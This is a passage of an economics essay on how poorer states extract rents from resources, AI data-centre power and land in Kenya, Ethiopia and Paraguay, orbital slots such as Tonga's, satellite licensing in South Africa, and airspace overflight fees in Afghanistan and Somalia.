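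If the owner kept the price at $60 forever, its profit of $20 million a year would be worth $200 million today. If it charged $80 and the substitute took 15 years to arrive, its profit of $40 million a year until then would be worth $304 million today. The higher price is better for the owner even though it ends the industry, so Chile's treasury may have been less short-sighted than it looks.

Lowering the price afterwards doesn't reverse the process. Once the buyers have built their plants, they have already spent the $200 million, so the owner must sell below $40 to win them back.

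If AI reduces the cost of research and construction to $50 million and the wait to three years, the owner loses either way:

| | Research and plants cost $200m, 15-year wait | Research and plants cost $50m, 3-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price that doesn't prompt research | $60 | $45 |
| Value of holding that price forever | $200m | $50m |
| Value of charging $80 until replaced | $304m | $99m |

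The high price still pays better than restraint, but the mineral is now worth only a third as much to its owner.

A buyer may refuse to fund research that its competitors could copy, which gives the resource's owner more time before a substitute appears. A government that fears losing its supply has a reason to fund the research anyway, and an export ban gives it a stronger reason than a high price does. A state that withholds a mineral to gain leverage may therefore lose that leverage sooner.

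### Which parts of the cycle AI could shorten

Haber made ammonia in the laboratory in 1909, and BASF had a working plant by 1913. Abreu and Fernandes report that other countries adopted the process only in the 1920s, and that in 1930, about 17 years after the first plant, it supplied just half of the world's fixed nitrogen (nitrogen converted into usable compounds).

AI is best suited to the early search for materials. BASF's Alwin Mittasch had to find a cheaper and more efficient catalyst than Haber's before the process could succeed commercially. Computers can now screen large numbers of possible materials before anyone makes a sample.

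Researchers are applying this approach to the strong permanent magnets in electric motors, many of which contain rare earths. *Data-driven high-throughput search for the accelerated discovery of rare-earth-free permanent magnets* (2025) describes a search for magnets without them. *High-throughput Discovery of Magnetic Rare Earth Transition Metal Alloys* (2026) covers alloys that still contain rare earths, and its candidate structures are available online. One of these alloys might reduce demand for a particular metal, but buyers would still depend on rare-earth suppliers.

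Before a predicted material can replace a mined one, someone has to make it in a laboratory and check that it stays magnetised in a hot motor. A manufacturer then has to produce it by the thousand tonnes at a price that carmakers will accept. A mine owner can ignore most predictions, but a good laboratory sample may discourage investors from opening new mines. The owner's price comes under real pressure once factories start to deliver the replacement, as they have with cobalt-free LFP batteries.

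If AI speeds up only the search for a substitute, a mineral owner could still have a decade or more while factories are built. If machines also design, build and run the factories, much of that time disappears. AI could also help the mine owner by cutting the cost of extraction, as the Guggenheim process did, though Chile's experience suggests the owner should do this before customers have built their own plants.

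### Elements with no substitute

Crops still need nitrogen, but the Haber-Bosch process let buyers get it from the air as well as from Chilean nitrate. Chile was unlucky that its mineral contained an element available in every country.

Phosphorus is harder for buyers to replace than nitrate. Plants need it to grow, no other element can substitute for it in living cells, and air contains almost none. Fertiliser makers get it mainly from phosphate rock. AI might help farmers use less of it or recover more from sewage and manure, but it can't design a crop that lives without phosphorus.

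Several countries export phosphate rock, though, so a small exporter acting alone still has little leverage.

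## Power and land for data centres in Kenya, Ethiopia and Paraguay

Data centres need electricity, but almost any country can generate it. Kenya, Ethiopia and Paraguay can do so cheaply and without burning fuel, because Kenya has underground steam and the other two have very large dams. Ethiopia and Paraguay have sold power to many bitcoin miners, which run computers around the clock to earn newly issued units of the digital currency. Kenya sought a large AI data centre but so far hasn't secured it.

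### Kenya's geothermal site

Olkaria, about 100 kilometres northwest of Nairobi, is the centre of Kenya's geothermal industry. Its wells supply steam day and night, so geothermal power suits a data centre better than solar or wind. KenGen, the state-controlled generating company, owns the land and runs a 342-hectare industrial park there, according to Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026). In 2023 the energy minister offered a local developer 60 megawatts at 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to The Star (2023). In February 2025 the government made 8,292 acres around Olkaria a special economic zone, which gives companies tax exemptions, according to KenGen (2025).

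In 2024, G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, planned to work with the local developer EcoCloud on a 100-megawatt campus that could grow to 1,000 megawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics. Microsoft then joined, and Zawya reported that G42 and Microsoft promised $1 billion and a first phase running within two years.

Two years later nothing was running. President William Ruto blamed a lack of power, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). Ruto said the project would need a third of Kenya's 3,000 megawatts of generating capacity, so that switching it on would mean switching off half the country. (Global Finance puts the capacity higher, at 3,840 megawatts.)

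That explains why Kenya couldn't host a gigawatt, but the first phase needed only about 3% of the country's generating capacity, so money seems a better explanation for its delay. Kenya had hoped to earn money from its geothermal steam, but Microsoft and G42 asked it to become their main customer. They wanted the government to guarantee that it would buy a fixed amount of computing capacity every year, and it wouldn't guarantee as much as they required, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026). Semafor's sources add that the National Treasury never approved the funding.

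Kenyan officials deny that the project is dead. The government's technology envoy told reporters that Ruto only meant to stress how urgently Kenya needs more power, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*. The smaller 60-megawatt EcoCloud site is still under discussion, and the telecoms group Airtel Africa has been building a 44-megawatt data centre at Tatu City.

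Ruto wants 10,000 megawatts of capacity by 2030. KenGen alone hopes to add 5,540 megawatts by 2034, three times its current capacity (Mann, *KenGen Seeks Investors for 5,540 Megawatts*, 2026). It is seeking about 1.55 trillion shillings, roughly $12 billion, for power plants and other infrastructure (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). One company has proposed powering AI data centres in Kenya with liquefied natural gas (Wanzala, *Greek firm eyes Sh194 billion smart-power system for AI-data centres*). That would give up the advantage of local steam.

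The profit on the power itself would be small. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year would pay $61 million at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. Ruto put the price of power from a new geothermal plant at 8 shillings, or about 6 cents, which leaves around 1 cent, or $9 million a year, before transmission costs. KenGen's older plants may generate more cheaply, but the country already uses their output.

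### Ethiopia's hydropower for bitcoin miners

Ethiopia legalised industrial bitcoin mining in 2022. According to Mariblock, the state utility, Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP), presented sales to miners as a way to earn foreign currency from "stranded power", meaning electricity that the grid couldn't deliver to anyone else. EEP charged 3.14 US cents per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price Kenya offered.

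Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP) earned about $220 million from cryptocurrency miners in the fiscal year to July 2025. That August its chief executive called mining a temporary measure and said EEP would sign no new contracts and would end existing ones, according to The Energy Mag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* (2025). Capital Newspaper's *EEP ends low-cost tariff for Cryptocurrency miners* (2025) reports that EEP replaced its flat price in December. Miners' rates now vary with the time of day and the amount of power available, according to Addis Insight's *Ethiopian Electric Power Announces Tariff Hike for Crypto Mining Operations* (2025).

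The miners stayed, and in the following fiscal year they paid more than $300 million, about 35% of EEP's revenue, according to Capital Newspaper's *El Niño drought threatens Ethiopian power supply to crypto miners* (2026). The article reports 39 mining contracts, 31 of them fully operational, and still gives the price as 3.2 cents, so the average price may barely have changed. At that price, $300 million buys just over 1,000 megawatts running all year. The miners paid EEP 50.4 billion birr, more than the 46 billion paid by the utility that serves Ethiopia's households and businesses, according to Ncube's *Data Miners Now Pay Ethiopia More for Power Than Its Own Utility* (2026).

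When the rains failed, water flowing into the reservoirs fell by nearly 20%, and EEP cut the miners' supply in steps from 98% of the contracted amount to 23%. It also warned that it might end the contracts. Nearly half of Ethiopians still have no electricity, so a government can hardly keep supplying miners while it cuts off homes.

EEP also protected its exports to neighbouring countries, which pay more. Capital Newspaper's *EEP’s power export revenue reaches $76.62 million in the first quarter* (2026) gives birr and dollar figures for July to early October 2026 that don't match. They imply export prices of 6 to 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on the currency used, but miners paid less in either case. "Technology companies", presumably mostly miners, paid about 8.3 billion birr that quarter, about a third below the previous year's quarterly average. This was 26.7% of EEP's revenue.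 (The newspaper calls it a share of domestic revenue, but its percentages only add up as shares of the total.)

A dispute in Ethiopia shows how little some of this hardware is worth. BitFuFu, a mining company listed in New York, had agreed to buy control of an 80-megawatt site, paid $4.1 million and installed 13,700 machines. In September 2026 the site's power supplier demanded unpaid bills within ten days and threatened to seize assets pledged as security, according to Capital Newspaper's *BitFuFu evaluates terminating $4.1M Ethiopian bitcoin mining deal amid power dispute* (2026). BitFuFu is considering pulling out and taking its machines back. The machines have a total book value of $1.74 million, or about $127 each, and each uses roughly $840 of electricity a year at Ethiopian prices.

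### Paraguay's share of Itaipú

Paraguay and Brazil built the Itaipú dam under a 1973 treaty. The dam can generate 14,000 megawatts, and each country owns half the output. Paraguay has fewer than seven million people and has never needed its whole half. Under the treaty it can't sell the surplus to a third country, so Brazil has taken it and paid compensation on top of the production cost. Since Brazil tripled that compensation in 2011, it has been worth roughly 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

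Cryptocurrency miners in Paraguay count as domestic customers, so they compete with Brazil for the country's electricity. In mid-2024 the state utility, ANDE, raised miners' tariffs by up to 16%, to between 4 and 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Brazil and Paraguay had agreed to charge $19.28 a month for each kilowatt of Itaipú's capacity until the end of 2026. A customer that uses its full kilowatt all month therefore costs ANDE about 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a miner pays 5 cents, ANDE keeps 2.4 cents to cover transmission and profit, compared with about 1 cent from Brazil.

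HIVE, a Canadian bitcoin miner, expanded to 300 megawatts in Paraguay in 2025 after buying a 200-megawatt site from another miner. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, supplying 300 megawatts all year would bring in $131 million in electricity sales, or about $20 per resident. Ethiopia's $300 million comes to little more than $2 per resident.

AI companies could use the same surplus, as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, suggested to senators in May 2025. But Paraguay's own demand is growing so fast that the country may need all its Itaipú power by the early 2030s. A data centre that opens in 2028 could be competing with Paraguayan households for power within a few years, as the miners in Ethiopia already do with households there.

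### What cheap power is worth to an AI company

One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. A price 3 cents lower therefore saves $263 million a year.

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that building one gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs $50 to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia equipment. The table uses the midpoint, $55 billion. It spreads the cost of the Nvidia equipment over five years and the remaining cost over twenty, and excludes interest and staff costs.

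| One gigawatt for one year | Cost, $ million |
|---|---|
| Chips and related equipment | 7,000 |
| Building, cooling and power equipment | 1,000 |
| Electricity at 7 cents | 613 |
| Electricity at 4 cents | 350 |

The 3-cent saving is about 3% of the total. Kenya doesn't yet have a gigawatt to supply, but if it did and could capture the whole saving by charging more, it would collect about $5 per resident per year.

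A short delay would cost the company more than that. Each month that the finished data centre waits for a grid connection wastes about $670 million of equipment and building costs, equal to two and a half years of cheap power. The company could order its chips later, but then it would lose a month's sales instead. Akimitsu notes that grids already can't connect new supply fast enough for AI data centres, so a developer may prefer paying 7 cents for power this year to paying 4 cents in three years.

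The saving from a cheaper site disappears if it is without power for 12 more days a year than the expensive one. Ethiopian Electric Power cut its supply to bitcoin miners by three-quarters. A cut of that size would cost the owner of a gigawatt of AI chips about $500 million a month.

If political risk in a poor country adds half a percentage point to the annual chance of losing the entire $55 billion site, the expected loss is $275 million a year, slightly more than the saving.

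Bitcoin miners accept conditions like these because their old machines are cheap and most of their spending goes on power. They also need little bandwidth. An AI company can train a model far from its users, but it needs fast and reliable links to serve customers. Ethiopia and Paraguay are landlocked, so their international cables must cross at least one neighbour. Kenya has undersea cables at Mombasa and is better placed to be a regional hub.

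Cheap power would matter more if chips cost less. If automated factories cut the cost of the chips and the building by 90%, a one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $1.4 billion a year with electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, and saving 3 cents a kilowatt-hour would cut that by almost a fifth. AI companies would then start to choose sites for their cheap power, as bitcoin miners do. That may still be years off if Korinek and Suh are right that chips will run short before energy does.

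### Who can pressure whom after construction

The obsolescing bargain applies to a data centre's building and electrical equipment, which stay where they are. On the figures above, these cost about $1 billion a year, so the owner would pay up to 11 cents more per kilowatt-hour before rebuilding elsewhere made sense. A host with a 3-cent advantage could therefore charge only 3 cents more than its competitors before construction, but about 14 cents more afterwards.

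But chips make up nearly two-thirds of the investment, and the owner can fly them out of the country. They also lose value quickly. At the 30% yearly loss that Trammell and Patel cite, $35 billion of chips would be worth only $12 billion after three years. The host's threat to seize them is strongest just after a delivery and weakens until the owner has to decide whether to send the next generation. A large cloud company can fill its data centres elsewhere first, which would leave the host with ageing machines and less income from power.

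The owner can also withdraw software updates, spare parts and access to its AI models. Seized chips could still run models that anyone can download, but the country would find it hard to buy more chips, because the US government controls exports of advanced chips and could refuse licences to a government that had seized some.

The host country may also have invested its own money. If Kenya built a gigawatt of geothermal plants for one customer and the customer left, Kenya would still owe the lenders. A long contract requiring the data centre to pay for power even if it used none would protect the government. Microsoft and G42 instead asked Kenya to promise to pay for computing even if it used none.

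### American control over data centres abroad

A government can normally regulate a data centre on its territory, but a second government can also claim authority over it if a company from that second country runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens, using public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with reported investments of $360 billion.

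| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The relatively few projects that American companies run are the expensive ones. Richardson and colleagues combine this with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also run 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government could claim authority over about 76% of the total.

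The true share could be higher, because the calculation treats every project with an unknown operator as non-American. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75% of the investment. If that held for the unknown projects, the total would be 88%. However, missing data on Chinese projects could mean the true share is lower. The count also stops in late 2024 and includes some plans that may never go ahead, such as Kenya's.

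Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim does not guarantee control, because the host can object and the company has to cooperate. Still, a government that leases land to an American cloud company shouldn't expect its territorial rights to settle a dispute with Washington. Using a domestic operator would remove one of the American claims, but the dependence on hardware would remain. Every AI project in the review for which chip information was available used American designs.

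A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese AI developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries because they couldn't import them. The developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to rented chips abroad, The Business Times reported that month in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

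The US licensing rule lowers Chinese bids for data centre sites in poor countries. A Chinese developer that can't get computing power at home might have paid Ethiopia well to host a gigawatt of American chips, and Ethiopia could have used that offer to bargain with American companies. Such a deal now needs a US licence. Chinese companies can still bid with Chinese chips, and they already operate data centres in Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. But G42 had to end its Chinese investments and remove Chinese equipment for its deal with Microsoft, so a host country may have to choose one side before it knows what the other would pay.

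### What could raise or lower the price of a site

Opposition to data centres in rich countries helps poor states bargain. On 3 November 2026 American voters went against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Each refusal makes the alternatives more expensive for developers. But most will probably try another American town before they try Olkaria, and people in poor countries can object too. Ruto faces an election in 2027 and has already told voters that the data centre would take half their electricity.

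Poor countries also start with little data centre capacity. Africa has 0.6% of the world's total, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). That leaves few experienced local builders or operators, and developers that want to avoid surprises usually build where others already have.

The Gulf states are the strongest competitors on land. They have cheap energy and can pay for the power stations and buildings themselves, which Kenya couldn't. G42 is developing a campus in Abu Dhabi that its backers want to expand to five gigawatts, more than Kenya's entire generating capacity. Kenya was therefore bargaining with a company that had a larger site at home. The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz may have made some investors more nervous about the region, which could benefit East Africa.

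Data centres in orbit might eventually compete with those on land. A solar panel in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight, and a data centre there needs no land or grid connection, though it does need satellite licences. Google announced a research project called Suncatcher in November 2025 and planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

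Google's researchers estimated the cost of launching enough satellite to supply one kilowatt, spread over the satellite's five-year life. At 2025 launch prices, it was more than $14,000 a year. If launch prices fall to $200 a kilogram, which the researchers thought possible by the mid-2030s, it would be about $800 a year. That is about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for the launch alone, compared with 7 cents for electricity in Kenya and 3.2 cents in Ethiopia. If building the satellite cost no more than building a data centre on the ground, customers in a country that charged much more than 9 cents could save money by moving their computing to orbit.

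## Orbital slots, satellite licences and overflight fees

Poor states have also tried to charge for the use of orbital positions and airspace. Colombia and other equatorial countries claimed the geostationary orbit above them but collected nothing. Tonga, which isn't on the equator, leased out positions in the same orbit. Afghanistan earns about $70 million a year in overflight fees, mostly from flights that don't land there.

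### The 1976 claim to the orbit above the equator

The higher a satellite flies, the longer it takes to circle the Earth. At about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, one circuit takes as long as one rotation of the Earth, so the satellite appears to stay still in the sky. A household dish aimed at it never has to move. This made the geostationary orbit ideal for television and long-distance telephone calls.

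Satellites that use the same frequencies interfere with each other if they are too close together. Van Fossen (1999), in *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga’s Satellite Venture*, puts the minimum spacing at two degrees of longitude, which leaves room for 180 positions, or slots, around the geostationary ring. Satellites on different frequencies can share a slot, so 180 is not a hard limit. In the late 1990s, American-owned satellites occupied almost half of the slots.

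In December 1976 Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire met in Bogotá and declared that the part of the geostationary ring above each of them was its national territory. The signature page in SSI's *SPS International Agreements* shows that Brazil signed as an observer, which is why some accounts count eight countries. The seven countries demanded that anyone placing a satellite permanently in their segments get permission first, and they refused to accept that satellites already there had any right to stay.

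The obstacle was Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bars states from appropriating outer space. The Bogotá Declaration, which JAXA's *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976) reproduces in full, gives three main reasons why the article shouldn't apply:

- The orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, so it belongs to the Earth and not to outer space.
- It is a scarce natural resource, and the UN had recognised that states have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources.
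- Nobody had agreed on a definition of outer space, so nobody could show that the orbit was in it.

The gravity argument is too broad, since every orbit around the Earth depends on the Earth's gravity, including the Moon's. The resource argument assumes that the orbit is already part of the country's territory, which was the point in dispute. The signatories had a stronger case when they complained that rich countries were dividing up the orbit in practice by filling it first, whatever the treaty prohibited.

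In 1977, equatorial states that claimed the segments of geostationary orbit above them told a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates orbits and frequencies, that its decisions about those segments didn't bind them. Other governments debated the claim in the 1980s but didn't take it seriously, according to *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002). Seventeen governments, including those of the United States, Japan and Germany, responded to a Colombian declaration with a joint ITU statement that such claims "cannot be recognized".

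The claimants also had nothing that satellite operators needed. A company could build a satellite in California, launch it from Florida and put it in orbit above Colombia without needing anything from the Colombian government. Colombia could have banned the satellite's signals at home, but one geostationary satellite can serve about a third of the globe, so the operator would have lost only a small part of its market.

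In 2002 Colombia asked the ITU for "equitable access" to the orbit. Indonesia, another signatory, ended up following the ITU's rules for a slot above its own island of Sulawesi. The Jakarta Post's *How Indonesia is losing strategic satellite orbital slot* (2020) reported that Indonesia could lose that slot to other countries on the waiting list unless it launched a new satellite by November that year.

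### How Tonga leased out slots

Tonga relied on the ITU's rules and made no claim to own the orbit. Those rules let almost any government reserve any unused slot free of charge, roughly in order of application, without showing that it had the money for a satellite. Mats Nilson, an American and former chief strategic planner at Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, noticed that Intelsat wasn't reserving slots over Asia and the Pacific. He had already tried to start a satellite company in the United States, but regulators there withdrew its permission because it lacked capital.

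In March 1990 Tonga applied for 16 orbital slots, nearly 9% of van Fossen's total. Five Intelsat members protested that Tonga wanted to hoard slots and lease them at a profit. In 1991 the ITU let Tonga keep six if it gave up the rest. Tonga soon added three more, giving it nine, none of them above Tonga. Only the United States, Britain, the former Soviet Union, China and Japan had more slots.

Nilson's company, Tongasat, had the exclusive right to market the slots for 50 years. The founders hoped for $2 million a year per slot, or $32 million a year for all 16. That would have been around $320 a year for each of Tonga's roughly 100,000 people. Under the planned split, government revenue would have risen by about a quarter.

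Actual income was much lower. Tongasat's first big customer, the American company Rimsat, put cheap Russian satellites into three slots and reported revenue of $12 million a year. Rent at the hoped-for rate would have taken half of that. Rimsat lost $10 million in 1994, fell $2.5 million behind on its fees to Tongasat and went bankrupt in 1995. The Russians, who still controlled its two remaining satellites from the ground, took them over and told Rimsat's customers to pay Moscow. Tongasat cancelled Rimsat's leases and signed an agreement with the satellites' new Russian operator.

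It isn't clear how much money reached the treasury. King Taufa‘ahau Tupou IV had recommended his daughter, Princess Pilolevu, as a shareholder in Tongasat. She soon held 60% of the company, and by 1998 was buying another 20%. That year she refused to explain how Tongasat divided its income with the state, and the company could not say how much it had paid. Her brother, the crown prince, was setting up a rival company and asked the cabinet to end Tongasat's exclusive rights. As in Zaire under the rulers Jackson and Rosberg described, the state had the internationally recognised right, but a few well-placed people controlled the proceeds.

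The ITU's approval did not stop an Indonesian company from moving an old satellite into Tonga's slot at 134 degrees east in July 1992. Tonga threatened to put a satellite in an Indonesian slot and jam the country's communications, then appealed to the ITU. In 1993 the two governments agreed to share the slot but disagreed about how long the agreement lasted. Tonga accused Indonesia of jamming the slot in 1996, and talks in Sydney broke down in February 1997. The two sides eventually adjusted their satellites so that both could operate there.

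Tonga did better against China, which in July 1994 put a satellite one degree away from another satellite in a Tongan slot. Japan, which had a satellite on the other side of China's, also protested. China agreed to move its satellite to another of Tonga's slots, and the satellite's owners started paying Tonga fees. In 1998 Tonga switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China, partly because China promised to help it earn more from the slots.

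Competitors also tried to keep Tonga's customers out of the American market. One asked US regulators to refuse approval for ground stations that used satellites in Tongan slots. Tonga could reserve a slot for satellites serving both Asia and the United States, but the US service needed American permission.

The ITU later acted against "paper satellites", meaning reservations with no real satellite behind them. *“Paper Satellites” and the Free Use of Outer Space* discusses the problem, using Tongasat as an example. Governments now have seven years to bring a slot into use, according to Advanced Television's *ITU rules causing problems for Indonesia*. Four Tongasat networks appear in the title of ITU's *Confirmation of a decision to cancel frequency assignments of satellite networks* (2010). A poor state can still apply for a slot cheaply, but it needs a partner with a satellite to keep the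 slot.

### What low-orbit networks still need from a poor state

Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, uses thousands of satellites a few hundred kilometres up. Each circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, and as one disappears over the horizon another takes over. The network passes over nearly every country and doesn't need a fixed slot above any of them.

A satellite operator needs a government to file its orbits and frequencies with the ITU. In 2023 SpaceX filed a network of 29,988 satellites through Tonga (de Selding 2023, *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home*). But about 190 other governments can submit the same kind of filing, so Tonga can't charge much more than the cheapest of them. In 1990, by contrast, Tonga had first claim to particular slots that other companies wanted.

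A poor state's stronger right is to license service on its own territory. A satellite can beam a signal into a country without permission, but an operator that wants to sell openly needs licences, local spectrum and a way to import terminals and collect payments. Ground stations need a licence too, though an operator can often build them in a neighbouring country.

The value of a service licence depends on how much residents can pay. If people's labor stops earning anything and they have no other income, permission to sell them internet access is worth little. Operators of satellites that carry data centres would need that permission even less, because they could send results down to any country that allowed it.

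### South Africa's ownership rule and Starlink

South Africa requires telecoms companies that run networks or use spectrum to be at least 30% owned by historically disadvantaged groups, mainly people whom apartheid excluded from owning businesses (Schutters, 2026, *Starlink still no closer to SA market access*). Satellite operators generally need three approvals, for a network, a service and spectrum (Moyo, 2026, *ICASA notice sheds light on Starlink’s path into SA*).

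Musk has criticised the ownership rule, and SpaceX has lobbied to change it. In December 2025 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, told the regulator, Icasa, to accept "equity equivalents", which let a foreign company invest in local development programmes instead of giving up shares. Many people saw this as a favour to Starlink, which Malatsi denies. Icasa replied in May 2026 that the law would have to change first, according to *Malatsi backs LEO operators as ICASA calls the shots* (Mawson, 2026).

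In June Icasa said it couldn't issue new network licences for the time being and suggested that operators buy existing ones (McLeod (2026), *Icasa's blunt message to Starlink and other satellite operators*). Starlink had not applied for any licence by then (Mzekandaba (2026), *No Starlink licence application in SA yet*). In August SpaceX raised the ownership rules again at hearings that were officially about spectrum fees (van Rooyen (2026), *SpaceX breaks cover at Icasa satellite spectrum hearings*). Schutters reported in October that a proposed telecoms law wouldn't make Starlink's entry easier.

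In November the business group Sakeliga asked the high court to set aside Icasa's decision and let Icasa accept equity equivalents (McLeod, 2026, *Court bid could open the door to Starlink in South Africa*). On 19 November, TechCentral's *Icasa to fight Sakeliga's court bid over 30% ownership rule* (2026) reported that Icasa had said it would oppose the case. Nearly a year after the minister's directive, the rule was still in force and Starlink was still outside the market.

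South Africa's position is stronger because Amazon, which is building a competing satellite network, has entered the market through a partnership with Herotel, a local internet provider. South Africans who want satellite internet may therefore not have to wait for Starlink. Existing companies also have reason to resist a special exemption. Telkom, a large South African operator, thinks Icasa's empowerment rules go too far but wants newcomers to face the same terms as everyone else (McLeod, 2026, *Telkom wants Icasa's BEE rules eased for everyone, Starlink included*).

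The disagreement may be more about control than money. Suppose Starlink's South African business were worth $100 million. If SpaceX sold 30% of it at full value, it would receive $30 million for a stake worth the same amount. Spending $30 million on local programmes would be a cost. A company that prefers the programmes is paying to remain the sole owner, and perhaps to avoid encouraging other governments to ask for shares.

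Keeping Starlink out also hurts South Africans, especially in rural areas where companies find it too expensive to lay fibre. Malatsi cited forecasts that satellite internet could benefit 8 to 12 million people in sub-Saharan Africa if growth is high and fewer than 1.5 million if it is low. He thinks the outcome will depend largely on how open regulators are and how much terminals cost.

### How states charge for overflights

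States have a much stronger legal claim to airspace than to orbits. The 1944 Chicago Convention recognises their sovereignty over their airspace and lets them refuse entry to foreign airlines' scheduled flights. The convention doesn't say how high airspace extends, but nobody disputes that airspace includes the altitudes where airliners fly.

The fees that states charge are supposed to reflect the cost of services such as air traffic control. EUROCONTROL, which bills airlines on behalf of European states, follows the principles of the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, that charges should be related to cost, transparent and non-discriminatory. Its formula is

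charge = unit rate × (distance in km / 100) × √(weight in tonnes / 50)

Each country has its own unit rate. In a EUROCONTROL paper, the rates range from €28.72 to €120.30, so the charge for a 350-tonne airliner flying 1,000 kilometres through one country's airspace would be between about €760 and €3,180.

Afghanistan charges $700 per overflight, whatever the distance or aircraft size. It raised the fee from $400 in August 2017, when it started managing its own air traffic control, according to *New overflight charges for Kabul FIR* (Selleck, 2017). The controllers stopped working when the Taliban took power in 2021, but the fee stayed. Pilots now announce their positions to each other by radio, so almost all of the fee is resource rent.

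Wars elsewhere have brought Afghanistan most of its recent overflight traffic. Flights rose from about 50 a day in May 2025 to 280 in June, when war between Israel and Iran closed other routes, according to an AFP report in Dawn, *Cash-strapped Taliban look to airspace for windfall* (2025). Traffic rose again during the 2026 war in Iran. Swissinfo's *Afghanistan’s Taliban tap Swiss, other travellers for flyover fees* reports almost 2,000 flights a week.

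| | Flights a day | Average fee | Income at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2020 | 400 | $700 | $102m |
| Afghanistan, May 2025 | 50 | $700 | $13m |
| Afghanistan, 2026 | about 285 | $700 | just over $70m |
| Somalia, official projection | 400 | about $233 | $34m |

The 2020 figures come from the former Afghan government, as cited in Amu TV's *Taliban reports significant revenue from Afghanistan’s airspace overflights*, and the Somali ones from Garowe Online's *What it means for Somalia to regain Class A classification of Airspace*. Somalia's average fee is simply the projected income divided by the number of flights. Afghanistan's 2026 income and Somalia's projection both come to less than $2 per resident. (In October 2026 the Taliban reported a rise of only about 50% in flights and revenue, according to عزیزي, in *سیمه‌ییزو شخړو د افغانستان د هوايي حریم له لارې ترلاسه کېدونکي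 عواید*, perhaps because they were comparing with a busier period.)

### Why airlines pay a government few states recognise

Airlines ask the Taliban for permission to cross Afghanistan, even though the Taliban would find it hard to stop an airliner by force. Most airliners cross at around 10,000 metres, out of range of shoulder-fired missiles, according to Swissinfo. A pilot's report from OPSGROUP, a network of flight crews and operators, describes emailing a Gmail address, getting an answer within 24 hours and sending copies of the aircraft's insurance and airworthiness papers. Some airlines pay through intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to avoid dealing with the Taliban directly.

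An airline that ignored Afghan airspace rules could get into trouble with its insurer and its own regulator, and the Taliban could punish it if one of its planes had to land in Kabul. As of August 2025, only Russia had formally recognised the Taliban government, but other states still accept Afghanistan's sovereignty over its airspace, and whoever controls the aviation ministry collects the overflight fee.

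Claims over airspace, orbital slots and satellite services have earned money when other states accepted the underlying rule and the claimant could obstruct anyone who didn't pay. Afghanistan meets both conditions, although foreign insurers and regulators do much of the enforcement. ITU rules supported Tonga's claim and the country could threaten interference, which was enough to collect fees from China but not to keep Indonesia out. Colombia had neither an accepted rule nor a way to obstruct satellite operators. South Africa can stop Starlink from selling openly, but so far this has brought it no investment or shareholding.

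Somalia's experience shows how much income from overflight fees depends on orderly collection. In 2022 the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, was collecting Somalia's fees, according to Horn Observer's *Somalia denies claims of airspace handover* (2022). Even so, the government invited bids the next year for a contract to recover money it was owed (Hiiraan Online, 2023). Somaliland, which broke away in 1991, says flights over its territory need its permission. In 2024 pilots reported a "fake controller" giving conflicting instructions on Somalia's radio frequency, according to Safe Airspace, a website that tracks risks to aircraft.

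### How the cost of a detour limits the fee

An airline will pay to cross a country's airspace only if doing so is cheaper than flying around it. *European route choice determinants* compared airlines' flight plans with the shortest available routes and found that in parts of Europe a longer route could lower both the charges and the total cost of a flight, including the extra fuel.

A 2026 ICAO presentation lists five typical routes for flights between South Asia and Europe, through western China, Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. When all five are open, an airline can easily avoid any one of them. War can close two or three at once, which makes the others more valuable.

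Suppose each extra minute in the air costs an airline $100. If the best way around Afghanistan takes 30 minutes longer and crosses Saudi Arabia, where Swissinfo puts the average fee at about $800, the detour costs $3,800, which is the most Afghanistan could charge. If Iran reopened and offered a detour of only five minutes for the same fee, the limit would drop to $1,300. The risk of flying over Afghanistan without air traffic control would also reduce what an airline would pay.

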